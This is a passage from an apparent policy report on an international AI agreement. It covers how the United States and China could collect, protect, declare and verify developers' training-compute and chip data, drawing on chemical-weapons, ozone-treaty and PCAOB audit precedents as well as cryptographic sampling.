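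The chemical act also relies on a neutral inspectorate. A commission of two governments would have none unless they created one, and the person most likely to leak a secret would be a member of the other delegation. Section 103 covers takings by OPCW staff and American officials, so it would not cover a company whose secret was leaked by a Chinese delegate. An AI statute would have to make the United States liable for the acts of foreign delegates as if they were its own. It should keep the shift in the burden of proof but cut the year's wait to perhaps 60 days, with a provisional payment while the case continues. Congress would be taking on a substantial liability, since a method that saved a rival a tenth of a compute bill like Anthropic's would be worth nearly $900 million every six months.

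Sanctions would deter more if they were quick and narrow. A company that used a leaked secret could lose access to American chips and cloud services once an agency had ruled against it, subject to court review. Fines for false or missing reports should grow with the size of the company. A fine of 1% of compute spending would have cost Anthropic $89 million for the first half of 2026. A senior executive should sign each report under oath, because the threat of prison deters executives at companies of any size.

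The security exception should let the president withhold details of a run but not its existence. For a run at a military site, the declaration could give the FLOP total and the quarter in which the run took place, but omit its location and purpose. The Pentagon would still find this disclosure painful, and Congress might refuse it. But if both governments can leave out whole runs, neither can rely on the other's total.

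Finally, the duty to report should end when the agreement does and, unlike the Defense Production Act, should have no expiry date of its own. The duty of secrecy and the right to compensation should continue after the agreement ends, because an AI agreement could lapse, as New START did, while each government still holds the other side's figures on companies' unreleased models.

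## Obtaining the data from companies in China and third countries

Congress would have little reason to pass such a statute unless China could declare the same facts about its own developers. Beijing could probably collect them more easily than Washington could, since Chinese companies seldom fight the government in court. Getting the data out of the country in a form that Americans would trust is harder.

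### What the Chinese state can collect

Many Chinese developers already have to file their models with the state. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion has had to give the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, a description of the algorithm and a self-assessment. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend this duty to chatbots and similar services and also require a security assessment. In practice, a company needs the regulator's clearance before it launches such a service. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites research that contrasts China's licensing of some AI systems with an American approach based on prohibitions.

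These filings would be of limited help to a commission, because the regulator mostly looks for forbidden content. A 2024 technical standard has developers check their models' answers to at least 2,000 test questions for illegal or harmful material. The application form reportedly includes a question about training compute, but no duty depends on how much was used. The measures also exempt any model not offered to the public in mainland China, so a company could use a very large model in its own research for a year without filing it.

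For unfiled models, the government can use broader laws. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to cooperate with regulators' inspections and to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data that those agencies need to protect national security or investigate crimes. Officials could probably use one of these laws to read a developer's workload log, and few developers would refuse. Planners also review the energy use of large data centers before construction, so they should know where most of them are.

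Chips are the awkward item to declare, because a truthful list of chips by site might include Nvidia processors that reached China in breach of American export controls. American prosecutors would want to know who sold them, and the Chinese government would have good reason to leave them out. The parties could avoid this problem by declaring each site's capacity in H100-equivalents without naming the chips. They could also promise not to use declarations in export cases, but the Commerce Department would find that promise hard to keep, because it enforces the export controls and would probably handle the declarations too.

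### Permission to send data abroad

Under the Data Security Law, a company may not give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. Fines run up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and an offender can lose its business licence. A treaty commission is probably not a law enforcement body, but an American delegation might include a Commerce Department enforcement official, and Chinese companies would not want to risk these penalties to find out whether the law applies.

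Under Chinese law, "important data" must also pass a security assessment before leaving the country. These are data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. The regulator has 45 working days to complete an assessment and can extend that, whereas START I gave a government seven days to answer an urgent concern.

The law on state secrets is broader still, because it lets officials decide which facts about the economy, science and technology are state secrets. A 2024 revision added protection for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if disclosed. Officials could classify everything about a cluster that mostly trains chatbots but does some work for the army, and an engineer who then described it to a foreign delegation would risk prison.

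These laws restrict companies and their employees much more than they restrict the state. The Data Security Law requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so an AI agreement could itself provide the legal ground for a transfer. China already declares chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has received several hundred OPCW inspections. Chinese law would therefore not stop Beijing from complying if it wanted to, but every figure would go through officials, who would always have a lawful reason to withhold something.

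### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

American regulators have dealt with this arrangement before, in accounting. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which record what the auditors checked and what they found. The board works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out for over a decade.

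The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) traces China's refusal to 2009, when the China Securities Regulatory Commission limited access to audit papers, citing national security. Sassi, Hung and Leung (2022), in *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement on inspection*, date the impasse from 2012, when American regulators brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms. A memorandum followed in 2013 and a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB judged that it was not seeing enough, and the pilot stalled. In March 2020 a new article of China's Securities Law barred companies from sharing financial information with American regulators without the Chinese securities regulator's consent, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The PCAOB complained in 2021 that the Chinese authorities insisted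 on a cooperative agreement but kept taking positions that prevented the two sides from finalising one or fully carrying it out.

Congress broke the deadlock with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the exchanges and the board, to ban trading in the affected companies' shares if Chinese authorities obstructed the board for three consecutive years. The first year counted was 2021, so the ban would have come in 2024. By the end of August 2022, the SEC had identified more than 160 such companies. The law firm memo *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (Davis Polk, 2022) puts the value of the companies at risk at about $1.5 trillion.

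On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the Chinese securities regulator and finance ministry. The two governments never published the text, reportedly because China asked them not to, and they described it differently. The PCAOB said it alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities. It also said it would see complete audit papers and could question anyone involved in an audit. The Chinese side spoke of mutual oversight and of "thorough communications" in planning the inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, quotes an official who said each side could inspect firms in the other's country.

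The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) records that the board itself chose which firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and told neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities until after the signing. It selected five audits, then two more in which the firms had done part of the work for another auditor. It added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong from September to November, reading thousands of pages.

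Chinese officials were involved at almost every step. The board sent its requests for documents to the Chinese securities regulator, which collected the papers and passed them on. The regulator also summoned the witnesses, from a list the board had given it in August. It said Chinese authorities would "take part in and assist in" interviews and testimony. Inspectors could look at personal data and some other restricted material but could not routinely take it away. To test the arrangement, the board asked for one batch of documents halfway through and another at the end, and both arrived on time. The board said the Chinese side had not withheld or redacted anything.

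On 15 December the board withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it. The board had an interest in announcing a success, but its later actions make its judgement more believable. In its first reports, in May 2023, it sharply criticised lapses at both firms, according to the Taipei Times. In November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. It could hardly have done this if its inspectors had seen only harmless papers.

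Sensitive material could still stay out of the inspectors' reach in two ways. First, a company could withhold it from its auditor, so that it never appeared in the audit papers. Davis Polk expected the audited companies to help decide whether the information they gave their auditors contained state secrets. Second, the most sensitive companies could delist. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would withdraw from the New York exchange. The board's first selections included companies that China had treated as sensitive, but the Congressional Research Service noted that none was managed by the central government.

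Access has lasted four years so far. In the second round, in the summer of 2023, about a dozen companies were due for review, including Didi and NetEase, and the board aimed over time to cover 99% of the market value of the companies that Chinese and Hong Kong firms audit. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that the board had again been able to do its job (Gensler (2023), in *Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms*). But the Office of Senator Rick Scott objected in a letter that the deal let the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some categories of information.

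The Trump administration has reopened the question of access. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, told senators that the board's new members would examine whether access was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026) and look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October Demetrios Logothetis became the first chair of the board to visit mainland China, and met the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). He also watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, so the board's inspections are no longer confined to Hong Kong. *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, says the American side repeated that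 it would not lower its standards for China.

### No stock exchange for AI

The two governments disagree about why China gave way. The PCAOB thanked Congress for the leverage of the 2020 law, while the Chinese securities regulator, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, credited mutual respect, professionalism and pragmatism. The timing supports the American explanation. Ten years of talks, litigation and pilot schemes had produced very little, and the protocol came when the trading ban was less than two years away. The law worked because Chinese companies wanted access to American stock markets, which only the United States could give them, and because it was automatic, so Beijing knew that an administration could not quietly waive it in exchange for help on another issue.

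But the terms also made it easier for China to agree. The inspectors wanted records of past audits, which would not help an American company copy a product. They began in Hong Kong, with Chinese officials present, and a company with too much to hide could give up its American listing. A commission could borrow some of these arrangements. For instance, it could hold its document reviews in a third city, and each government could publish in advance the criteria it would use each year to judge whether the other had given it full access.

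Threatening to delist Chinese companies from New York exchanges would not reliably produce the data. A law that did so would put pressure on Alibaba and Baidu, which trade there, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have trained some of China's best models, do not. Delisting Alibaba over a training run would also not reveal the run.

Advanced chips are the closest substitute for access to American investors, because Chinese developers want them as badly as Chinese companies once wanted that access. But the United States already withholds many of these chips on security grounds. To reward disclosure with chips, it would have to offer to sell China more of the hardware that it believes makes Chinese AI dangerous. Congress would probably oppose such an offer, and might be right to do so.

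The delisting law was also one-sided. An American board inspected Chinese auditors under an American statute and decided for itself whether China had complied. China would not accept a commission on those terms, and would want the same access to OpenAI's records that the Americans had to Moonshot's. That leaves reciprocity, in which a government that does not receive data stops sending its own. Reciprocity gives a government a real incentive to comply if it mainly wants to know what its rival is building. The incentive is weak for a government hiding a training run, which would have to choose between exposing the run and losing information about its rival, some of which it may get from spying anyway.

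American officials also could not just ask the companies directly. In July 2026 Chinese technology firms refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress, which observers took as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The firms had no obligation to meet the delegation, and the visit came as Washington was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. Still, the refusal suggests that a commission would get no answers from the companies without Beijing's approval.

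A commission with better technical checks could ask for less access. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The audit inspections are presumably an example of oversight. The paper says the mechanisms vary in maturity, so the parties would probably have to rely on people reading records for the first years of an agreement.

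### The European Union and a small club

The United States might begin with a smaller agreement among governments that trust each other, such as Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union. The EU would bring the strongest legal powers, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based.

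The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies book their compute well ahead, the notice should often arrive before training ends. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the training compute, training time and number of parameters, and supply it on request.

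Article 91 lets the European Commission demand further documents if it states the legal basis and purpose of the request. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are a much better deterrent than the fixed daily fines in the American chemical weapons act.

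These powers cover most of the information needed for a notice of a large training run. They are less useful for a cap on capability research, because the Act doesn't require developers to break down their compute by purpose. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so national governments would have to declare the training runs for those systems themselves.

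The European Commission's ability to use the data for a treaty depends mainly on Article 78 of the AI Act, which covers confidentiality. Officials may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers under the Act, and they must delete the data once they no longer need them for the original purpose. They therefore could not send a developer a questionnaire written for a treaty body. It is less clear whether they could reuse a figure they already hold. Article 78 allows them to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. A foreign AI regulator could qualify, but a delegation of diplomats and intelligence analysts almost certainly would not. A developer could also argue that "necessary" means necessary for the purposes of the AI Act.

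The EU could fix this fairly easily by naming the treaty body as a permitted recipient in an agreement with other countries, because such agreements bind the EU's institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation. There is a precedent in nuclear reporting, where operators of civil nuclear plants report their stocks of material to the European Commission, which passes the accounts to the IAEA under a 1973 agreement. The companies file once, and the same figures are used under both European law and the treaty.

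Membership would also give the club a second source on American developers. If Anthropic notified the European Commission of a model and the United States declared the same run with a different FLOP total, someone would have to explain the difference. A developer could delay the comparison by launching later in Europe, and American officials might object to foreigners checking their declaration against an American company's filings. But if friendly governments could not accept such checks, their club would be poor preparation for an agreement with China.

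### Training on chips in another country

A developer in one state may train on chips in another. OpenAI and its partners have been building a large data center in Abu Dhabi, and Chinese developers have rented chips across Asia. If each government declares only the runs on its own territory, a developer can avoid declaration by splitting a run between countries. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company does 6 × 10^25 in Texas and 6 × 10^25 in Abu Dhabi. The whole run is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold, but neither government has to declare its part.

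The developer's home state should declare the run, because only the developer knows its total compute. The host state should declare the chips, because its officials can visit them and can require records from the site's operator, even if that is a cloud company from a third country. A shared reference number would let the commission match the two declarations. Under a cap on research, the compute should count once, against the developer's home state. Otherwise an American company's run in Abu Dhabi could count against both the American and Emirati allowances, or against neither.

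Not every state would join, so the rule needs a fallback:

| Developer's state | Host state | Who declares the run | Who declares the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Party | Developer's state | Host state |
| Party | Not a party | Developer's state | Developer's state, from records that its company must secure by contract |
| Not a party | Party | Host state, as an upper limit worked out from cloud records | Host state |
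| Not a party | Not a party | Nobody | Nobody, though a chip maker's state can report what it exported |

The law of the country where the data is stored may block access to it. The EU's Data Act, for example, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU or member state law. The Act recognises foreign demands based on an international agreement, so the parties should provide for the transfer of cloud records in their agreement. A Chinese developer's records in Malaysia fall outside the Data Security Law's rule on data stored in China, but Beijing could still treat their contents as a state secret.

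Companies can also change their nationality. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and a developer facing a cap might do the same or set up a subsidiary for its largest run. A rule based on where a company is registered would encourage such moves. The agreement should instead determine a developer's home state by who controls it and where its senior researchers work. The old home state should keep declaring the company's runs until another party confirms in writing that it has taken over.

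## Choosing between company-level declarations and national totals

After a home state collects its developers' figures, it has to turn them into a declaration, and the parties have to agree how detailed that declaration will be. Suppose the home state has three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, which hold 60, 30 and 10 units of compute. The table shows what the other party would receive under five options, from least to most revealing.

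| Option | What the other party would receive |
|---|---|
| Bare certificate | A signed statement that the country kept to the agreement |
| National total | 100 units of compute |
| Figures by coded company | Company 1: 60; company 2: 30; company 3: 10 |
| Named company figures | Alder: 60; Birch: 30; Cedar: 10 |
| Records of single runs | The developer, FLOP, dates and site of each run |

A bare certificate is very hard to check because it gives the other party no figure to compare with what it already knows. A total is more useful, because a country that declares 100 units would need to explain the difference if chip sales and satellite pictures suggest it has about 150.

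Replacing company names with codes would protect companies in an industry with hundreds of similar firms, but not three developers of such different sizes, because anyone who knows which is the largest could work out the names. Codes would be useful mainly in everyday correspondence, in case a message reaches the wrong person.

The choice among the other options depends mostly on whether the agreement's limits apply to a whole country, to each company or to each training run. A declaration less detailed than the limit usually cannot show compliance. The treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer both depend on data from private industry, but they differ in this respect.

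### Chemical plants and ozone-depleting gases

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires data on particular plants because it aims to stop anyone diverting chemicals from them into weapons. *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for Schedule 2, the middle of the Convention's three danger levels. Each state must declare the national total of each Schedule 2 chemical its industry produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with the trade broken down by country. It must also declare each plant site that handles more than a set amount in a year (1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical). The site declaration gives the owner, the address, the capacity of each plant, last year's quantities and next year's plans. Above ten times the set amount, the site is subject to routine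 inspection.

Companies below the threshold still count towards the national total. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, American trading companies and "undeclared" facilities report their imports and exports to the bureau, which adds the amounts to the national totals without sending the individual reports to the OPCW.

The convention also gives the OPCW's staff more detail than it gives other governments. The staff receive the whole declaration. Another government can ask for the list of sites, with their owners, addresses, main activities and the names of their chemicals, but it is not entitled to the quantities or capacities. A commission of two governments could limit detail in this way only if a neutral office received the full declarations.

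The Montreal Protocol limits each country's production and consumption of gases that damage the ozone layer, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Because these limits apply to whole countries, national totals are the right figures for checking them. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/11*, governments report their production, imports and exports of each substance every year and may mark the figures confidential. The secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, combines confidential figures with those of other countries before publishing them. Another government can see the original figures if it promises in writing to keep them secret.

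A national total can be treated as secret, probably because some countries have only one producer of a given substance, so the total is that company's output. Combining countries' totals hides each company's output only if enough countries make the substance. In 2023 only three parties reported making bromochloromethane, 4,430 tonnes between them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025). If each had a single producer, each producer could subtract its own output and learn the combined output of the other two. A country with one leading AI developer would have the same problem, and a commission of two countries could not solve it by combining their figures, because each government could subtract its own.

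Readers can sometimes calculate undisclosed figures from a combined total if some of its parts are published. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) gives the European Community's 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances as 317,890 tonnes. It also gives separate figures for five of the twelve member states, which add up to 52,243 tonnes. The other seven, including France, Britain, West Germany and Italy, must therefore have consumed 265,647 tonnes between them. The report doesn't allow a reader to divide that amount further, but if eleven members had published their figures, a reader could have calculated the twelfth's by subtraction.

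### When the exporter and the importer disagree

National totals allow one useful check. If one country declares that it exported 50 tonnes of a chemical to another, the second should declare that it imported 50 tonnes. The OPCW makes this comparison every year, and the figures usually disagree. In the declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, or 70%, showed a discrepancy (OPCW (2025)). They involved 89 states. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives a similar rate for 2019, 581 out of 817, or 71%.

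Most discrepancies have mundane explanations. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes officials who enter litres instead of kilograms, or who read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because their country uses a decimal comma. Some declare the weight of a whole mixture instead of the chemical in it. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in the exporter's declaration for one year and the importer's for the next. An exporter may also name a country that the goods only passed through as their destination.

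Two countries can declare different totals for the same trade even when every company has obeyed its own country's law. In one of the OPCW's examples, both countries make a company report its trade only if that company alone exceeds the treaty's one-tonne threshold. Several exporters fall below it and report nothing, so their government declares 1.2 tonnes while the importing government declares 2.6. When the OPCW (2017) reviewed states' explanations for the mismatches in 2015, differences in how they applied the agreed rules were the most common, ahead of typing errors.

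To resolve a mismatch, the OPCW's secretariat writes to the states concerned. Each state checks its records and chooses a cause from a list. For some causes, this reply also amends its declaration. In emails, the states refer to the mismatch by a code to avoid naming the other country. A state that finds no error can choose "not identified", which confirms its original figure, so both states can confirm figures that conflict.

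Trade data reported under the ozone treaty show a similar gap. By August 2025, parties had reported exports of 690,054 tonnes of controlled substances for 2023 but imports of 627,557 tonnes, a difference of about 9%. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/12*, which the parties adopted in 2012, lists shipments around the new year, incomplete data and illegal trade as possible causes of such gaps. Until then, the reporting forms had covered where exports went but not where imports came from. The decision added the origin of imports to the forms, but reporting it is voluntary.

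The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) reports that 44 of the 52 exporting parties named at least some destinations for 2024, covering 99% of exports by weight. Only 96 of the 167 importing parties named any sources, covering 72% of imports. The secretariat sends countries the relevant totals from their trading partners so that they can look for discrepancies with their own figures. Many governments also try to prevent discrepancies by consulting each other before a shipment leaves, and 112 countries and the EU use a voluntary scheme to do so, according to UNEP OzonAction.

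A commission could compare figures for AI chips in the same way, with one country declaring what it exported and the other what arrived. It should expect many mismatches even when both governments report honestly. They might convert the same chips into H100-equivalents at different rates, or count a training run that lasted from November to February in different years. Several small buyers could each fall below a reporting threshold but together own enough chips for a large run. The parties can prevent some of these problems by agreeing on one conversion table and one rule for dates, and by applying thresholds to the sum of all companies' holdings.

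If the mismatch rate were anywhere near 70%, though, a mismatch would be poor evidence of cheating, and a government that wanted to hide chips could blame paperwork errors. To find out what happened, officials would have to check individual companies' invoices. Each government should therefore keep the company records behind its totals, even if the commission normally sees only the totals.

### What Birch learns about Alder

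Suppose the country with three developers declares only its total of 100 units, and Birch learns that total. Birch subtracts its own 30 and knows that Alder and Cedar have 70 between them, so Alder has at most 70. Alder actually has 60, so Birch's upper estimate is 10 units, or about 17%, too high.

Statistical offices face this problem whenever they publish totals for an industry with few firms. Many of them use the p-percent rule, under which an office withholds a total if the second-largest company could use it to estimate the largest company's figure to within p per cent. If T is the total, x₁ the largest figure and x₂ the second largest, the office withholds the total when

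T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the combined holdings of all the smaller companies, which is also the error in the second company's estimate. Here it is 100 − 60 − 30 = 10. The office can publish if p is 10, because the right side is then 6, but not if p is 20, which makes the right side 12. Offices usually keep their value of p secret, because a company could use it to narrow its estimate further.

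The rule tests Birch's estimate of Alder because it is the most accurate estimate any of the three can make. Alder, subtracting its own 60 from the total, would put Birch at no more than 40, which is 33% too high. Cedar would put Alder at no more than 90, which is 50% too high.

If a country has only two developers, each can subtract its own figure from the national total to find the other's exactly. This would happen if Cedar closed, leaving Alder and Birch with a total of 90. The left side of the rule would then be zero, which is below any percentage of Alder's figure. A statistical office would normally merge such a small category with a neighbouring one, but a government could not merge its developers with another country's without giving up the national total that the agreement requires.

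Combining three developers' figures also protects them less than it seems to, because the rule works only if Birch knows nothing about Cedar's compute. Outside researchers publish estimates of AI companies' compute. If those estimates showed that Cedar has between 8 and 12 units, Birch would know that Alder has between 58 and 62. If Cedar published its exact compute before selling shares to the public, Birch would know Alder's figure exactly. Changes in the total can also identify a company's chips. For example, if the total rises from 100 to 125 in the quarter when Alder opens a data center, anyone could guess that the added chips are Alder's.

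These calculations matter most for domestic rivals. A Chinese delegation that receives the American total has no American developer's figure to subtract, so it learns less than an American developer would. It would be in Birch's position only if it got one company's number from a public filing or a spy. A government can therefore reasonably give the other delegation a total that it would not publish, but it should keep that total from its own developers, who could infer more about their rivals from it.

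### One large run or three small ones

Declaring only national totals protects companies but makes compliance harder to verify. Suppose the agreement bans any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a country declares that its developers used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for training during the year. That total could come from a single run over the limit or from three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, all within it.

A complete national total below 10^26 FLOP would show that no single run reached that level, but the total for a country with several advanced developers would almost always be higher. Declaring the number of runs as well would not help much. Three runs that total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP average 4 × 10^25, but one of them could have used 1.1 × 10^26 and the other two 5 × 10^24 each.

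The smallest addition to the national total that would work is the size of the largest run. If the country declares that its largest run used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a single record of a larger run could prove the claim false. The figure would also reveal information about Alder, since most readers would guess that the largest run was Alder's.

Several proposals for AI agreements limit the size of individual runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. National totals would not show whether any run had broken the limit, because many permitted runs could add up to more than 10^24 FLOP. The coalition would need records of individual runs, and the plan would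 also give it inspectors where the chips are kept.

A national total can also hide a company's breach of a cap on capability research. Suppose each company may spend at most 20% of its compute on such research, and the country declares that it used 20 of its 100 units this way. If Alder used 12 units, Birch 6 and Cedar 2, all three complied. But the total would be the same if Alder broke the cap by using all 20, a third of its compute, while the others did no such research.

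The parties could avoid this by capping the country's total research and letting its government divide the allowance among developers, which is roughly how the ozone treaty works. The commission would then need only a total. But the government could give the whole allowance to Alder, the developer most likely to build the next dangerous model. A national limit works for ozone-depleting gases because a tonne of a given gas does the same damage whichever company made it, but twenty units of research at one leading developer are probably more dangerous than the same amount spread over three.

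### Sealed records and a random sample

With cryptographic commitments, the commission could have a sealed record of every run without reading most of them. The developer writes a record of the run's FLOP, dates and site, adds a long random number and calculates a hash of both. Its government gives only the hash to the commission. If the commission later asks to see the record, the developer supplies it with the random number, and the commission calculates the hash again. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since the developer sealed it.

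The random number makes a stolen list of hashes useless to a rival. A record of a training run has only so many plausible values, so without the random number a rival could hash each one until it found a match.

The commission should choose which records to open only after it has received all the hashes, and neither government should control the choice. Each government could submit a sealed random number, and the sum of the two would determine the sample once both were opened. The draw is random as long as at least one government chooses its number honestly. If a developer refuses to open a record or has lost it, the commission should treat the record as false, since otherwise a developer that cheated could claim to have lost any record that would expose it.

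Suppose a country seals 50 records in a quarter and one is false. If the commission opens 5 at random, its chance of drawing the false record is 5 in 50, or 10%. If it opens 10, the chance is 20%. The table adds two cases in which the country cheats more.

| False records | Chance of drawing at least one if 5 of 50 are opened | If 10 of 50 are opened |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 20% |
| Five | 42% | 69% |
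| One in each of four quarters | 34% | 59% |

Sampling is good at exposing habitual false reporting but is likely to miss a single violation. To have a 90% chance of finding one false record in 50, the commission would have to open 45, which would save little work over reading them all. A 20% rate is still close to what governments accept for chemicals. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 18% of the Schedule 2 sites open to routine inspection, but only 3% of those in Schedule 3.

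An honest developer's records are as likely to be opened as a dishonest one's. If the commission opens 10 records out of 50, there is a 20% chance that the other delegation will see the record of Alder's most valuable run. The commission could reduce the harm by opening records six months or a year after the developer sealed them, when the model is probably on sale and the dates no longer give away a launch. The delay would do little to reduce reliability because the developer cannot rewrite a sealed record, but the commission would discover violations later. In urgent cases, it would need a way to open a particular record at once.

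Some commitments, such as Pedersen commitments, also let anyone combine 50 sealed numbers into one sealed sum. The country can open the sum to show that the runs add up to its declared total, while the individual figures stay hidden. This would stop a government from declaring one total and sealing records that add up to another. A developer could still seal a false number, so inspectors would have to compare each opened record with evidence from the developer's computers.

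A sample also cannot include a run that has no record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that finding undeclared uses of compute is a separate task. To do this, the commission has to compare the sealed records with the chips available. A site with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If its sealed records and declared idle time account for only 38 million, the remaining 70 million are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. National totals of chips are therefore useful even when they contain no information about any particular run.

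The parties could combine these methods by size, as the chemical treaty does. With a limit or notice threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a state would openly declare each run above it and name the developer. It would seal a record of each run between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and include smaller runs only in a total. Many of the best models of 2026 would fall in the sealed range, so the commission would learn that they existed and could open some of the records. If the parties lowered the main threshold to 10^25, the sealed range should move down with it. For a cap on research, a state would have to declare each company's total compute and research share openly, because these figures cannot be safely added together in a country with two or three leading developers.

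### Who checks a state that vouches for its own companies

When a government certifies a total, the other party has to trust that the government is honest and that it noticed if one of its companies was not. Ozone reporting shows how little a total reveals about either. Eritrea first reported consuming hydrofluorocarbons equivalent to 169,266 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, just above its limit of 169,249, then corrected the figure to 169,245. Mozambique corrected its consumption from 1,184,182 tonnes to 652,110, against a limit of 655,255. The treaty allows corrections, and both countries may simply have found mistakes, but another government could not tell from the totals whether they had.

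China's experience with CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and foam, was more serious. All countries should have stopped producing it by 2010, except for exempted uses. In 2018 scientists found unexpected emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. The EFCTC, a fluorocarbon industry group, said the emissions might be linked to unregulated production and use in China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, traced the source to illegal production, according to the Cooling Post's *Report highlights unexplained CFC emissions*. By early 2021 levels of the gas were close to their pre-2008 average (Environmental Investigation Agency, 2021).

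Illegal producers do not report their output, so an honest government could have reported accurate totals for every factory it knew about and still missed the illegal production. Air samples exposed it because the gas leaks out and spreads around the world, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

The ozone treaty still relies heavily on governments to examine themselves. In November 2025 its parties invited the countries concerned to look into their own emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and to report anything new, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Under the chemical treaty, the OPCW also sends inspectors to companies. None of its 200 industrial inspections in 2024 recorded an "uncertainty" about compliance, but 108 ended with a recommendation that the state add information to its declarations. Errors in declarations also led to three inspections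 at plants that were not subject to inspection. These are mostly paperwork errors, but the OPCW could find them only because it had each plant's name and address.

Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could supplement technical checks on AI. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but are uncertain how well they would work, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Employees would also need somewhere to report other than their own government, which may be the one hiding the violation.

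A government could make its certificate more believable by having an auditor compare the developers' records with those of cloud providers. The auditor should be from outside the ministry that promotes the AI industry, and should sign the declaration and list the companies it could not check. This would help detect a company that deceives its government. If the government itself is lying, its auditor may be lying too, so the other party needs the right to choose some of the records to be checked, as the American audit board did in China.

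## Checking company data without handing it over

Checking whether a sealed record is true requires evidence from the developer's chips, logs and models, which also contain the secrets that the declaration leaves out. Inspectors could look at part of this evidence under agreed limits, or a computer could examine it and release only the result. A third option is to let inspectors read almost everything, on the theory that the other state can probably steal it anyway.

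### The host team at a chemical plant

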